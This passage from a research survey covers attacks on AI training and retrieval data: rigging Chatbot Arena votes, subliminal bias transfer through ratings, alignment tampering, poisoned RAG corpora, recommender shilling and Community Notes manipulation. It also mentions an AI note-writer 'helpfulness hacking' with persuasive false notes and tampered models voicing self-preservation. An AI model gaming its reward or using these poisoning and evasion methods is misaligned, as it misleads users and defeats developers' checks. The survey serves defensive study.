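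The researchers then simulated attacks using the site's past votes. Moving one of the top five models by a single place took between 163 and 3,125 votes. Lifting the fifth-placed model to first took 3,127 votes, but casting them required 206,000 prompts because the site chooses models nearly at random and the target rarely appears.

Min, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging*, found that attackers can also raise a target model's rank by voting in contests where it doesn't appear. The site fits all the models' scores together with the Bradley-Terry formula, so a model's rank depends partly on its past opponents' scores. If the target has often beaten model C, votes that raise C's score also raise the target's. In simulations with 20,000 rigged votes, this method lifted models by about ten places on average, compared with four when attackers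 voted only if they saw the target. In one test, the target gained at least five places without appearing in any of the new contests.

### Countermeasures against fake votes

Huang and colleagues estimate that an attack would cost about $440 without defences, almost all of it for training the classifiers. They recommend logins, limits on votes per account and CAPTCHAs (puzzles meant to stop bots), which force an attacker to pay for more accounts or for each vote. Rejecting repeated prompts could be more effective, since the attacker would need a new classifier for each prompt. Each classifier costs about $2.20, so the 206,000 prompts in the example above would cost over $450,000.

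Identifying dishonest voters is harder. A statistical test can flag accounts whose votes differ from those of ordinary users, but an attacker can copy the public ranking whenever the target is absent. Huang and colleagues propose publishing slightly wrong scores, so that anyone who copies them stands out. Adding more noise exposes more attackers but makes the leaderboard less accurate.

Min and colleagues tried three defences against their own attacks:

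- Suspending accounts that cast the same vote many times in a row removed 80% of the gain from an attacker who abstained whenever the target was absent. Random votes get around this.
- The statistical test caught one version of their more efficient attack until about 20% of its votes imitated ordinary users. Detection then fell to 20%, and the attack lost less than 15% of its effect. A second version was hard to detect without any changes.
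- Discarding votes for a model with less than a 30% expected chance of winning still left gains of six or seven places. It would also discard honest votes for a weak model that happened to give the better answer.

Chatbot Arena already had bot protection and rate limits, and in January 2025 its operators knew of no real attempts to manipulate the ranking. Both studies measured ranks, and neither trained a language model on rigged votes. The 3,127 votes in Huang and colleagues' example are about 0.2% of the 1.7 million in the simulation. They can change a ranking because the top models' scores are close together, but in most of the label-flipping experiments, changing a model required flipping several percent of the labels. Training on votes for one company's model would also teach that model's general style rather than a particular claim. An attacker who wanted to spread a claim would need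 to know only which answer contained it, not which model wrote the answer.

### Ratings of meaningless text

Two studies from 2026 suggest that ratings can pass on a preference even when the rated text is unrelated to it. In *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels*, Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues (2026) had Qwen2.5-7B write lists of numbers. A second copy of the model, instructed to love a certain animal, acted as the judge. For each prompt, the researchers marked as chosen the list whose probability rose most under that instruction, and as rejected the one whose probability rose least. DPO on these pairs made the first model more likely to name the animal as its favourite, and swapping the labels made it less likely. The effect was clearest for cats and lions and weakest for pandas.

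Kim and Choi (2026), in *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, looked for the same effect in reinforcement learning, using a judge that scored eight attempts at each prompt. They established it in 17 of 48 set-ups with models of 1 to 2 billion parameters. The shifts were small, typically changing the relative likelihood of two animal names by about 7%. Kim and Choi detected no transfer when the judge came from a different model family.

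Someone clicking a thumbs-up button can't tell by looking which list of numbers a cat-loving model would favour. They could calculate it with a copy of an open-weight model, but that would take a lot of work for a slight change. The results are more worrying for developers who use one model to judge another, because reading the rated answers wouldn't reveal the problem.

### When honest ratings favour a bias

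The preference data can favour a bias even if every rater is honest. Developers often build preference pairs from the model's own answers, and a label records which answer is better but not why. Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026) exploited this in *Alignment Tampering* by fine-tuning Qwen2.5-7B so that, when a prompt contained a certain common phrase, nearly half of its answers were good and mentioned "AI", while the others were worse and didn't.

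GPT-4.1 ranked four answers to each of 5,120 prompts, and the researchers paired the best with the worst. Only the chosen answer mentioned AI in 41.2% of the pairs, and only the rejected one did in 0.12%. When two answers were otherwise similar, GPT-4.1 preferred the one without the word "AI" 79.4% of the time, so it didn't favour the word itself. Human raters produced a similar imbalance, at 36.1% and 1.3%.

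Training on these pairs with either DPO or PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm, raised the share of answers that mentioned AI from 19% to 100%. DPO had much less effect in *LLM Hypnosis* and in the BenchDoor experiments. A plausible reason for the difference is that this model already wrote the biased answers often, so DPO only had to make them more frequent.

The bias spread only if the biased answers were also better. When a reward model picked the best of 16 answers, a slight advantage in quality raised the share of biased answers from 11.0% to 33.2%, but the share didn't rise without that advantage. The method also amplified nine other biases, including promotion of Tesla, claims that one sex is superior, and talk of self-preservation.

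Hahm and colleagues then used the same pairs to train reward models for two ordinary models that had no built-in link between quality and bias. Mentions of AI rose from 10.0% to 21.4% in one and from 11.0% to 15.0% in the other. The pairs therefore carry some of the bias, but most of the increase in the main experiment seems to depend on the model being trained. Four independent reward models that slightly penalised the word also scored the biased answers higher because those answers were better, so replacing the preference data with clean data would not have solved the problem.

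Two reward models designed to ignore irrelevant features limited the bias to 59% and 67% of answers, but the answers also improved much less. The researchers' own detector, which looks for two distinct clusters of answers with different scores, had a false positive rate of 56%.

Hahm and colleagues leave open whether ordinary training ever links quality and bias this strongly. An outsider might try to create the link by posting helpful forum answers that all contain the same brief promotion. Readers could upvote the answers because they are helpful, and a pipeline that turns votes into labels would then mark them as chosen without the attacker faking any votes.

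## Experiments on poisoned retrieval corpora

A promotion slipped into helpful forum answers depends on readers' votes, but a page in a retrieval corpus doesn't, because software chooses what the model reads. In experiments on such corpora, researchers plant texts, ask questions and check the answers, but they don't train a model on those answers. The results therefore apply only to the step where a planted claim enters a chosen answer or a judge's verdict, before preference training.

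### From a question to an answer

Retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG, gives a language model documents to read before it answers. It usually works like this:

1. In advance, an encoder (a model that turns text into a list of numbers, called a vector) processes every passage in the corpus. Passages on similar subjects get similar vectors.
2. When a question arrives, an encoder turns it into a vector too.
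3. The retriever compares the question's vector with those of the passages and fetches the $k$ most similar ones, often five.
4. The language model receives the question and the fetched passages, and writes an answer.

The score in the third step is

$$S(Q,T_i)=\mathrm{Sim}\big(f_Q(Q),\,f_T(T_i)\big)$$

where $Q$ is the question, $T_i$ is a passage, and $f_Q$ and $f_T$ are the encoders for questions and passages. Sim is usually the dot product of the two vectors, or the cosine of the angle between them.

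Suppose vectors had only two numbers and the retriever fetched the two highest-scoring pages. A question about web browsers becomes (0.6, 0.8). One genuine page at (0.8, 0.6) scores 0.96, and another at (0, 1) scores 0.80. A planted page at (0.28, 0.96) scores 0.94, so it replaces the second genuine page. The planted page only has to outscore the lowest-scoring page that would otherwise be fetched, and its accuracy doesn't affect its score.

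### PoisonedRAG and its two conditions

*PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2024; published at USENIX Security 2025) set the pattern for later attacks. The attacker picks a question and a wrong answer, and can add texts to the corpus but can't read it. In the main version, the attacker also has no access to the retriever or the language model.

A planted text must meet two conditions: the retriever has to fetch it, and the model has to believe it. Zou and colleagues wrote a separate part for each. The first part is simply the question, since no text is more similar to a question than the question itself. The second is a short passage, written by GPT-4, that presents the wrong answer as fact. They compared this design with simpler ones on Natural Questions, a public set of questions with a corpus of 2.7 million Wikipedia passages:

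| Planted text | Planted share of the fetched texts | Wrong answer given |
|---|---|---|
| The question alone | 100% | 3% |
| Nonsense tuned to the retriever | 99% | 1% |
| The false passage alone | 48% | 69% |
| The question and the false passage | 96% | 97% |

The third row is important for judging what an ordinary outsider could do. A false passage without any retrieval trick worked on 69% of these questions, on 57% with 8.8 million web passages (MS-MARCO), and on all of them with 5.2 million Wikipedia passages (HotpotQA). Someone who publishes plausible false articles on a subject has therefore already done most of what the attack requires.

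When Google's PaLM 2 wrote the answers, the full attack succeeded on 97% of questions from Natural Questions, 99% from HotpotQA and 91% from MS-MARCO. It worked about as well on a corpus of 21 million Wikipedia passages. When an AI agent ran its own searches over several steps, the success rate fell to between 52% and 72%.

These rates depend on planting five texts per question in a system that fetches five. Five texts are about 0.0002% of 2.7 million passages, but planted texts made up 96% of what the model read. The attack succeeds less often when the model also reads more genuine evidence. *TriShieldRAG* (Mohanty, Patel and colleagues, 2026) cites a success rate of 41% for the original attack when the system fetches 50 texts. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) goes too far in stating that the attack works only when planted texts outnumber those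 with the correct answer among the fetched texts.

### Attacking without knowing the question

A person who plants web pages rarely knows the exact questions a developer will ask. *POISONCRAFT* (Shao, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack that doesn't require this knowledge. It leaves the answer correct but makes the model recommend the attacker's website, whatever the question. This is closer to changing what a model favours than planting a single wrong fact is.

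Each planted text contains a recommendation of the site, ten words common in questions, and a string of words that a program has tuned to the retriever. The attacker needs a copy of the retriever and a sample of questions like those users will ask. In the experiments, this sample was a fifth of the test questions, and the attack targeted the rest.

The attack also needs far more texts. Shao and colleagues planted enough to make up 0.5% of the corpus, about 13,400 texts for Natural Questions and 26,200 for HotpotQA. With five texts retrieved, OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini then recommended the site for 32% of the questions in Natural Questions and 96% of those in HotpotQA. They attribute the gap to the greater variety of questions in Natural Questions, which makes a sample less representative of the rest. With a different retriever, the rates fell to 15% and 68%.

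The attack worked poorly against retrievers that the attacker had no copy of. In tests on three of OpenAI's encoders, at least one planted text reached the top 50 results for only 3% to 6% of questions. The attack also depended on tuned strings, which are word lists that any reader would notice, and it failed completely without them. An outsider who wants to influence a whole subject without knowing the retriever would probably do better by writing ordinary pages.

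### One planted text per question

*ToxicRAG* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2026) cut the number of planted texts to one per question. Each planted text presents the wrong answer as news. It says that the correct answer used to be accepted, describes made-up events that overturned it, and cites authorities that supposedly support the wrong answer.

This design distinguishes whether a planted text is retrieved from whether it changes the answer. On Natural Questions, with Meta's Llama-3-8B writing the answers, PoisonedRAG's design ranked a planted text first for 90% of questions but produced the wrong answer for only 32%. The news-style texts ranked first for 47% of questions and produced the wrong answer for 88%. A text that explains away the competing evidence can change the answer even when other texts rank above it.

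However, the corpora in this comparison were small. The researchers indexed between 115 and 127 genuine passages for Natural Questions, 200 for HotpotQA and 9,139 for MS-MARCO, then added 100 planted texts to each. The attacks' success rate was lowest on the largest corpus, at 61% to 63%, compared with 74% to 91% on the others. The researchers also ran each test only once and drew separate samples of questions for different attacks, so small differences between attacks mean little.

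Results for the same attack can differ greatly between studies. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* had introduced a one-text attack a year earlier, and Mohanty and colleagues list its published success rates as 86% to 98%. When Lu and colleagues tested its two versions on their own small corpora and models, they measured rates of 28% to 77%.

### Text that reads normally

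Corpora are commonly screened by perplexity, a measure of how poorly a language model predicts a text, which is high for garbled text. *SilentRetrieval* (Qian, 2026) presents an attack designed to pass this filter. The attack takes the genuine passage that ranks first for a question and changes some of its words so that it will still rank well after a sentence is added. A language model then adds a sentence that states a wrong answer in the same style as the passage.

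Qian's main test used made-up target answers and 361,000 passages, far fewer than the full Natural Questions corpus. One text was planted per question. It reached the top ten for 84.6% of questions, and GPT-4 judged that the model endorsed the wrong answer for 57.5%. When the false claim was removed from the planted text, the endorsement rate was 21.3%, so the claim can't account for the whole 57.5%.

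The planted texts had an average perplexity of 32, close to the 28 of genuine ones, and a perplexity filter caught 8.7% of the planted texts. Ten annotators with research experience flagged 14.7% of the planted passages as suspicious, compared with 7.3% of the genuine ones. With 150 passages of each kind, that difference could be due to chance.

Fluency may be less of an achievement than these numbers suggest. Qian's version of PoisonedRAG had a perplexity of 413, but Zou and colleagues found that perplexity couldn't reliably separate their planted texts from genuine ones, since GPT-4 had written much of each planted text. *Beyond Explicit Refusals* (2026) reports that planted texts were more predictable than genuine ones on a set of financial questions, so a filter that removed the least predictable texts would mostly have removed genuine ones.

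### Shifting opinions

Most of these experiments use questions with one short correct answer, such as who played a film role, because a program can check the result. Answers to such questions reveal little about a model's values. Mohanty and colleagues describe FlippedRAG, an attack that instead changes the stance of generated answers on contested topics. Shao and colleagues describe an earlier opinion attack in which the attacker must know the question's topic, but not its wording or the contents of the corpus.

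Those requirements suit an outsider campaigning for a cause, who knows which topic to target and for whom a consistent slant across many answers comes close to a change in values. But contested topics tend to attract many genuine pages, and a planted page has to compete with them to be retrieved.

The success rates in the table below come from very different set-ups.

| Study | Planted texts | Genuine passages | What the attacker knows | Success |
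|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zou and colleagues | 5 per question | 2.7 to 8.8 million | The question | 91–99% |
| Shao and colleagues | 0.5% of the corpus | 2.7 and 5.2 million | The retriever and similar questions | 15–96% |
| Lu and colleagues | 1 per question | 115 to 9,139 | The question | 61–91% |
| Qian | 1 per question | 361,000 and 8.8 million | The question and the retriever | 55–58% |

The first row gives results for PaLM 2, the second for GPT-4o-mini with five texts retrieved, and the last for Llama-2-7B. Most of the models in these studies are small or several years old. *Architecture Matters* (2026) cites a benchmark of 13 attacks and seven defences in which planted texts still worked in more advanced RAG systems, but systems built on Anthropic's Claude resisted them much better than others did. A success rate on one model, whether high or low, is therefore no guide to the rate on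 another.

### What protects a corpus

*Poisoning the corpora of protein design systems during pre-training and retrieval* (Koilakos, Provatas and colleagues, 2026) gives the best measurement of what keeps a planted record out. The study attacked ProDVa, a system that designs proteins from a written request. ProDVa's corpus holds 712,248 records, each pairing a description with a protein. An encoder finds the 16 descriptions closest to the request, and fragments of the matching proteins become building blocks. A protein language model then writes a new sequence from these blocks and from single amino acids, the units that make up a protein.

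The researchers inserted records that carried a harmless sugar-binding section and changed nothing else in the system. They made 100 requests in two forms, one using the fixed template that the corpus descriptions also follow and the other asking for the same thing in ordinary language. They call it capture when a planted record gets into the 16, and the table shows how often this happened.

| Planted records | Templated requests | Ordinary language |
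|---|---|---|
| One per request, with an unrelated description | 0% | Not reported |
| One per request, with the same meaning in other words | 21% | Not reported |
| One per request, closely matching its wording | 58% | 97% |
| 1,500 general ones, written without knowing the requests | 14% | 60% |

The jump occurred because planted records faced weaker competition from genuine records when the request was in ordinary language. For a templated request, the sixteenth-closest genuine description had a similarity of 0.93, because so many genuine records shared the template. For a request in ordinary language, it was 0.83. A planted record with a similarity of 0.90 would therefore have succeeded only for the request in ordinary language.

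Capture also rose steadily when the researchers removed genuine records from the corpus. They attribute the lower rates to the corpus's size and repetitiveness, not to any security feature of the retriever. Removing records made the corpus smaller and less repetitive, so the test can't separate the effects of size and repetition.

Results from text corpora suggest that the size of a corpus matters less than the number of genuine passages that closely match the question. PoisonedRAG succeeded on 95% of the Natural Questions with a corpus of 21 million passages, because few genuine passages match a question as well as a copy of it does. When Qian enlarged a corpus from 100,000 to 21 million passages, the share of questions for which the planted text reached the top ten fell only from 86% to 74%. Many of the added passages must have been unrelated to the questions. The attack's success rate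 fell further, from 60% to 42%, perhaps because the planted text was now retrieved alongside better genuine passages.

This makes obscure subjects attractive to attackers, as *LLM Hypnosis* suggested for user ratings. Few genuine pages cover a new product or a rare disease, so a planted page needs only modest similarity to the query to be retrieved.

When a planted record was among the 16 retrieved, 62% to 66% of requests produced a different protein from the one the system designed without it, and 19% to 26% produced one with the planted section. No design from the clean corpus contained that section. The closely matching record was retrieved for 97% of requests in ordinary language, and 21% of those produced a protein with its section, which is about 20% of all ordinary-language requests. The researchers tested only one design system, and they checked sequences by computer without making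 any proteins.

The same study also poisoned the training data of two 300-million-parameter protein models with examples containing a trigger. When 1% of the training data carried the trigger, the models needed roughly 5,000 to 12,500 poisoned examples before most triggered outputs contained the attacker's sequence. In one case, 200 examples were enough when the poison was rarer but arrived mostly late in training. An operator can repair a retrieval system at once by deleting the planted record, but deleting a training example does not change a model already trained on it.

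### Filters, reranking and isolation

The simplest defences rely on features that planted texts don't need to have. Zou and colleagues removed exact duplicates, but this had no effect because GPT-4 had written each text separately. They also reworded each question before the search. This lowered the attack's success rate on Natural Questions only from 97% to 87%, because a reworded question means much the same thing and so has a similar vector. With one retriever, rewording raised the success rate of Shao and colleagues' attack from 31.9% to 33.2%.

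Filters that analyze the retrieved passages more closely can also fail. *InceptionRAG* (2026) splits a false claim across two ordinary-looking passages so that neither stands out. It reports that the attack remained effective against two statistical filters when eight of the ten retrieved passages were genuine.

In reranking, a second model reads the question together with each fetched passage and reorders the passages. In Qian's tests, this cut the attack's success rate from 57.5% to 46.8%. When the attacker tuned the planted texts against the same reranker, the rate rose back to 51.2%.

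Isolating the passages from one another reduced the attack's success more. The model answers the question once for each passage, without seeing the others, and the system returns the most common answer. A single planted text among five can then affect only one answer and can't discredit the other four passages. The attack's success rate fell to 38.2% with five passages and 31.4% with ten. Adding reranking and a keyword search lowered it to 21.3%, but the system took eleven times as long to run as normal. Planted texts without a false claim also scored 21.3%, so the combined defences may have removed most of the attack's effect.

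Mohanty and colleagues describe RobustRAG, the system that inspired this test, as provably tolerating a limited number of corrupted passages. That protection fails if planted texts make up most of the retrieved passages, as they did in PoisonedRAG. Voting is also better suited to questions with short answers. Preference data contains many prompts that call for longer ones, such as how to treat a back injury, where five pieces of advice may agree in part and differ in emphasis.

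### Three layers with the same weakness

Since an attacker can tune a text to get past one check, it seems sensible to combine several. Mohanty and colleagues built a defence with three layers:

1. A screen examines each document by itself for signs such as repetitive wording or an exact copy of the question.
2. A trust score reorders the fetched texts. It gives 45% of the weight to the source's label, 35% to overlap with the other fetched texts and 20% to similarity with the question.
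3. Claude, Mistral Small and Llama 3.2 all answer from the remaining texts, and the system accepts an answer that at least two of them share.

They tested it on PoisonedRAG's planted texts, then on the same texts with the copied question removed and an ordinary title added. The table shows attack success.

| Corpus | Defence | Original texts | Adapted texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | None | 79% | 56% |
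| Natural Questions | Three layers | 1% | 62% |
| HotpotQA | None | 89% | 86% |
| HotpotQA | Three layers | 10% | 85% |

Almost all of the defense's protection came from one check in the first layer, which looked for a copy of the question. When the attacker left the question out, the layer blocked none of the 500 planted texts. On Natural Questions, leaving it out lowered the attack's success rate against an undefended system from 79% to 56%, but the other two layers then raised the success rate slightly.

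The trust score failed because it favours texts that resemble one another, and texts that support the same false claim share a lot of vocabulary. The researchers had expected the overlap measure to favour planted texts only once they made up a majority of those retrieved. It did so at 21% on Natural Questions, 25% on HotpotQA and 56% on MS-MARCO. The score failed even though the source labels marked the planted texts as untrusted, which a real defender couldn't count on.

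To study the vote, the researchers fixed how many of the five texts were planted:

| Planted texts out of five | Attack success | Average agreement among the models |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | 0.94 |
| 1 | 13% | 0.92 |
| 2 | 42% | 0.90 |
| 3 | 60% | 0.84 |
| 4 | 81% | 0.84 |
| 5 | 99% | 0.96 |

The models agreed most when all five texts were false. They come from three companies, but they read the same passages, so their mistakes weren't independent. On several questions, the other two models outvoted Claude when it had the right answer. Even without an attack, the models disagreed for harmless reasons on 11 of 100 questions, and the system responded by discarding a genuine text.

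Agreement among models is therefore a poor test of whether the corpus is clean. A developer might have three judge models compare pairs of answers and keep only the pairs on which they agree. If all three judges read the same search results, poisoned results could mislead them in the same way. Giving each judge different sources would address this more directly than adding a fourth judge.

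## Recommender systems: fake profiles, fake votes and Community Notes

Online shops and film services have learned from strangers' ratings for decades, so they have the longest record of attacks on preference data and defences against them. Their recommender systems predict what a person will like from what that person and others have rated, bought or clicked. Shilling means adding fake profiles or ratings to such a system to promote or demote an item. *Shilling Recommender Systems for Fun and Profit* (Lam and Riedl, 2004) described producers who give a recommender false information so that it suggests their products more often than their competitors'.

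### How three fake profiles lift a book

Collaborative filtering predicts one person's rating of an item from other people's ratings. It starts from a table with a row for each user and a column for each item, most of it empty. Matrix factorisation fills the gaps by giving each user $u$ a short list of numbers $a_u$ and each item $i$ a list $b_i$, and it predicts the rating as $a_u\cdot b_i$. Training looks for the numbers that minimise

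$$\sum_{(u,i)\in\Omega}(r_{ui}-a_u\cdot b_i)^2+\lambda\Big(\sum_u\|a_u\|^2+\sum_i\|b_i\|^2\Big)$$

where $r_{ui}$ is a real rating, $\Omega$ is the set of ratings that exist, and the $\lambda$ term keeps the numbers small. A common method solves for the items while the users' numbers stay fixed, then for the users while the items' numbers stay fixed, and repeats.

Take a bookshop where ratings run from −2 to +2 and one number per user is enough: +1 for people who like cookery books and −1 for people who like thrillers instead. With the users' numbers fixed, the best number for a book is

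$$b=\frac{\sum_u a_u r_u}{\sum_u a_u^2+\lambda}$$

summed over the people who rated it. Three cookery readers have rated a new cookbook −1, −1 and 0. With $\lambda=1$ this gives $b=-2/4=-0.5$, which is also the predicted rating for any other cookery reader. A rival cookbook stands at +0.5, so the shop recommends the rival.

The publisher now opens three accounts. Each rates well-known books as a cookery reader would, so its number is close to +1. Each also rates the new book +2. This gives $b=(-2+6)/(6+1)=0.57$, and the new book overtakes its rival. For thriller readers the same three profiles lower the prediction from +0.5 to −0.57, so a fake profile helps only with people it resembles. *Attacks on collaborative recommender systems*, a set of lecture slides, explains that resemblance also matters in older recommenders that search for users with similar tastes. Accounts that only rate the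 target don't work there, because a fake profile must be among the nearest neighbours of many real people.

Two fake profiles would have left the book at 0.33, below the rival. If 300 readers had rated it in the same proportions, the publisher would have needed 234 fake profiles. In both cases the fakes make up roughly half of the book's raters, but in a shop with 20,000 users, three accounts are 0.015% of all users and 234 are 1.2%. Research on recommenders usually states the poison ratio as a share of all users, so even a tiny ratio can mean that fakes supply half of an obscure item's ratings.

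### Attacks with fewer accounts

The first attacks followed fixed rules. In a random attack, fake profiles give random ratings to everything except the target, and in an average attack they rate each item close to its average. A bandwagon attack adds ratings of popular items, which link the profile to many real users. *Poisoning Attacks and Defenses in Recommender Systems* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2024) explains that such attacks need little knowledge of the data but become easy to detect once defenders work out the pattern.

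Li, Wang and colleagues (2016), in *Data Poisoning Attacks on Factorization-Based Collaborative Filtering*, calculated the fake profiles instead of building them from a recipe. They assumed the attacker knows the algorithm, its settings and all the ratings. A program trains the recommender with some random fake profiles, calculates how a small change to each fake rating would alter the predictions, adjusts the ratings and repeats. The attacker can also aim for a "light trace", raising one item while disturbing other recommendations as little as possible. On film ratings from 138,000 users, the calculated profiles shifted predictions more than random ones. The researchers plotted the effect against the share of fake users but did not look for the smallest share that works. *Influence Function based Data Poisoning Attacks to Top-N Recommender Systems* (2020) studied attacks on the short lists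 of recommendations that users see, rather than on predicted ratings.

According to *IndirectAD* (Mao, Wang and colleagues, 2025), fake-profile attacks typically need fake users equal to at least 1% of the user base, or 10,000 accounts on a platform with a million users. The paper's own attack uses 0.1% or 0.05%. It first finds a "trigger item" that is easier to promote to the chosen users than the target item. The fake profiles include both items, so the recommender learns that people who like one tend to like the other, and promoting the trigger also promotes the target. The attacker needs part of the platform's data but doesn't need to know which algorithm the platform uses.

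The table shows how often the target entered a user's top 20 when the recommender used a form of matrix factorisation.

| Dataset and users targeted | Fake accounts | Without attack | With attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon books, users with similar tastes | 10 | 0% | 1.14% |
| Amazon books, users with similar tastes | 5 | 0% | 0.38% |
| Amazon books, a random third of users | 10 | 0% | 0.40% |
| Amazon books, a random third of users | 5 | 0% | 0.01% |
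| MovieLens films | 3 | 5.36% | 6.51% |
| MovieLens films | 1 | 5.82% | 6.20% |

An earlier attack with the same number of accounts achieved nothing in any of the four book tests, but IndirectAD's effects are still small. The first two percentages fit a target group of about 1,050 people. If so, ten accounts got the book recommended to 12 people, and five accounts got it recommended to four. On MovieLens, the two results without an attack differ by almost half a point, which is more than the gain from one fake account. IndirectAD reduces the number of fake accounts needed for shilling, but these results don't show that a handful of accounts can make a book popular. Mao and colleagues also note that an attack on a live platform would face obstacles absent from their datasets, such as the cost of registering accounts and bot-detection software.

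### Detecting fakes, tolerating them and bounding their effect

Profile detection looks for accounts that behave unlike real ones, and attackers have adapted to each version. In 2005, Su, Zeng and Chen described "group shilling", in which organised attackers hide among normal users and escape the usual detection methods. Li and colleagues' basic attack picks films at random for its fake users to rate, and a t-test comparing their choices with those of real users exposes it. A second version, which imitates real users' rating behaviour, is slightly less effective, but the same test no longer finds a significant difference. Other methods might still detect it, since a test that compares averages can miss some patterns.

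Mao and colleagues ran two detectors against IndirectAD and measured each by its AUC, the chance that it rates a random fake profile as more suspicious than a random real one. Guessing gives 0.5. A published detector scored at most 0.22, so it usually rated the fakes as less suspicious than real users. Reversing its scores would have given at least 0.78, but a defender would not know in advance to do this. The second detector, which looks for unusual pairs of items, scored 0.72. When only 30% of the fake profiles contained both the trigger and the target, this fell to 0.61, and the attack lost almost half its effect. Even an AUC of 0.72 is little use for finding ten fakes among thousands of accounts, because a threshold low enough to catch most of them would also flag a large share of the honest users.

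Robust factorisation allows for some fakes getting in by treating a few rows of the table as if they could contain anything and finding a simple pattern that fits the rest. This works best against profiles that contradict everybody else. The publisher's accounts in the bookshop agree with real cookery readers about every book but one, so they fit the pattern well. Li and colleagues add that one mathematical guarantee for factorisation assumes that training finds the best possible solution, which it rarely does.

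A certified bound is a proof that fewer than a certain number of fakes cannot change the outcome. In the bookshop example, two fakes can never lift the new cookbook past its rival if no account's number can exceed 1 and the honest users' numbers stay fixed. Such proofs are much harder for real factorisation, which recalculates everyone's numbers after each change. *Keeping up with dynamic attackers* (2025) develops bounds for attackers who adapt as new data arrive, and tests them on a reward model instead of a recommender. That reward model is linear, with fixed text features, and learns from a public dataset of helpfulness scores, so it has the same simplifications as the theory papers on label flips.

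### One attack on both kinds of data

In *Preference Poisoning Attacks on Reward Model Learning*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024) tested attacks on both recommendation and language data, as well as on simulated robots and video games. For recommendation, they turned Amazon ratings of home and kitchen goods into preference pairs by comparing the ratings attached to two reviews. For language, they used 30,000 pairs of answers with labels showing which was less harmful, and trained a reward model based on LLaMA-7B. The attacker can only flip labels, and the simplest method is to flip the pairs in which the losing answer most resembles the one the attacker wants to promote.

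The language data was extremely vulnerable. The attacker promoted the answer that a clean reward model scored lowest, and succeeded 100% of the time after flipping 0.3% of the pairs, or about 90. In another test, with RLHF, the language model chose a randomly selected target answer 93% of the time after 1% of the labels were changed, compared with under 1% before. Wu and colleagues explain that the dataset covers relatively few prompts and contains many identical answers, so a few flips can affect most of the evidence about a given answer.

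This is the same weakness that made the new cookbook easy to promote. It also limits what the 0.3% figure means for a model's values, because the attack promotes one answer rather than an attitude that appears across many prompts. The language results come from a single run. In the robot simulations, flipping 10% of the labels gave success rates from just over 50% to about 90%, and no attack method was best in every domain. The poison ratio that works on shopping data is therefore a poor guide to what would work on a language model, even with the same kind of attack.

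### Why a Community Note needs support from both sides

X uses matrix factorisation to decide which Community Notes the public sees. Volunteers write these short corrections to misleading posts, and other volunteers rate each note as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful. A simple majority vote would let the larger political camp decide which notes appear, so X looks for notes that appeal to people who usually disagree with each other. Meta and TikTok have adopted versions of the system.

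The algorithm scores the three possible ratings as 1, 0.5 and 0, and models the rating that user $u$ gives to note $n$ as

$$\hat r_{un}=\mu+i_u+i_n+f_u f_n$$

Here $\mu$ is the general tendency to rate notes as helpful, $i_u$ is the user's generosity, $f_u$ is the user's viewpoint and $f_n$ is the note's slant. The algorithm learns viewpoints from past ratings, and in practice they closely match the political left-right divide. $i_n$ is the note's helpfulness after accounting for the other terms. The basic rule publishes a note if $i_n$ is above 0.4 and $f_n$ is between −0.5 and 0.5.

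Training penalises large values of $i_n$ five times as heavily as those of $f_n$ (the weights are 0.15 and 0.03). The model therefore attributes a good rating to helpfulness only when shared politics cannot explain it. Suppose there are two camps with viewpoints +1 and −1, $\mu$ is 0.17 and all raters are equally generous. If ten people from the first camp rate a note as helpful, the best fit gives it a helpfulness of 0.14 and a slant of 0.69, so it stays hidden. If the ten ratings come from five people in each camp instead, the helpfulness is 0.82 and the slant is zero.

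This rule makes it hard to promote a note, because an attacker needs accounts with a convincing history on both sides. Burying a note is easier. If the second camp's five raters mark the note as not helpful instead, its helpfulness drops to 0.33 and X doesn't show it. Either camp can block a note, which is what the designers want when the objections are honest.

### Training note writers on the ratings

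In *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs*, Li, De and colleagues (2025), some of whom work on Community Notes at X, propose using these ratings to train language models that write notes. They call the method reinforcement learning from community feedback. A reward model would learn to predict how different types of user rate a note. The developer would combine those predictions into an expected helpfulness score, $i_n$, and train the language model to maximise it. Humans would still rate every note before publication.

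Volunteers' ratings would then shape a model directly, through a reward computed with the bridging rule. Two problems could arise even without an attacker. The proposal warns of "helpfulness hacking", where a model learns to write persuasive, neutral-sounding notes that are false. It also predicts that a model trained only on this reward would settle into a bland style that offends nobody.

X opened Community Notes to AI writers in 2025. In *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, Li and Bakker (2026) ran one of these AI writers from November 2025 to January 2026. It searches the web, checks whether there is enough evidence, and writes and filters a note. They compared its 1,614 notes with 1,332 human notes on the same posts, using 108,169 ratings. Politically neutral raters scored the AI notes about ten points higher on a 100-point scale. Left-leaning raters favored them by almost as much, but right-leaning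 raters by only about one point, so the claim that AI notes did better across the political spectrum depends on that very small margin.

X published 13% of the AI notes and 18% of the human ones. Li and Bakker attribute the difference to timing, because AI writers may respond only after users have flagged a post, and later notes collect fewer ratings. When they counted only people who had rated every note on a post, the AI notes scored slightly higher for helpfulness (0.21 compared with 0.18).

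R Street Institute's *AI Writers on Community Notes* covers all AI writers on X from September 2025 to March 2026. They produced 31,464 notes, and their monthly share of new notes grew from 0.2% to 12.7%. X showed 18.0% of the AI notes, twice the rate for human notes, though the two groups wrote about different posts. The ratings on these notes are already a large public record of how people judge AI-written text. A developer can infer from high ratings that people with different views found a note helpful, but not that the note is true.

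### What a dishonest minority can suppress

In *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation*, Truong, Wu and colleagues (2025) fed simulated ratings into X's open-source Community Notes code. Each run had 20,000 notes, 10,750 raters and 1.8 million ratings, in a pattern that matched the real network. Because the researchers set the true helpfulness of every note, they could count the algorithm's mistakes. Even with only honest raters and no political polarisation, the algorithm left roughly 30% to 40% of helpful notes unpublished.

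They then added "bad raters" who recognise helpful notes and deliberately mark them down. When these raters targeted all helpful notes and made up about 12% of all raters, the system published only unhelpful notes. X has a filter that removes raters whose ratings match the final verdict less than two-thirds of the time. It caught most bad raters while they were rare, but beyond about 12% their ratings shifted the verdicts, so the filter no longer flagged them as outliers.

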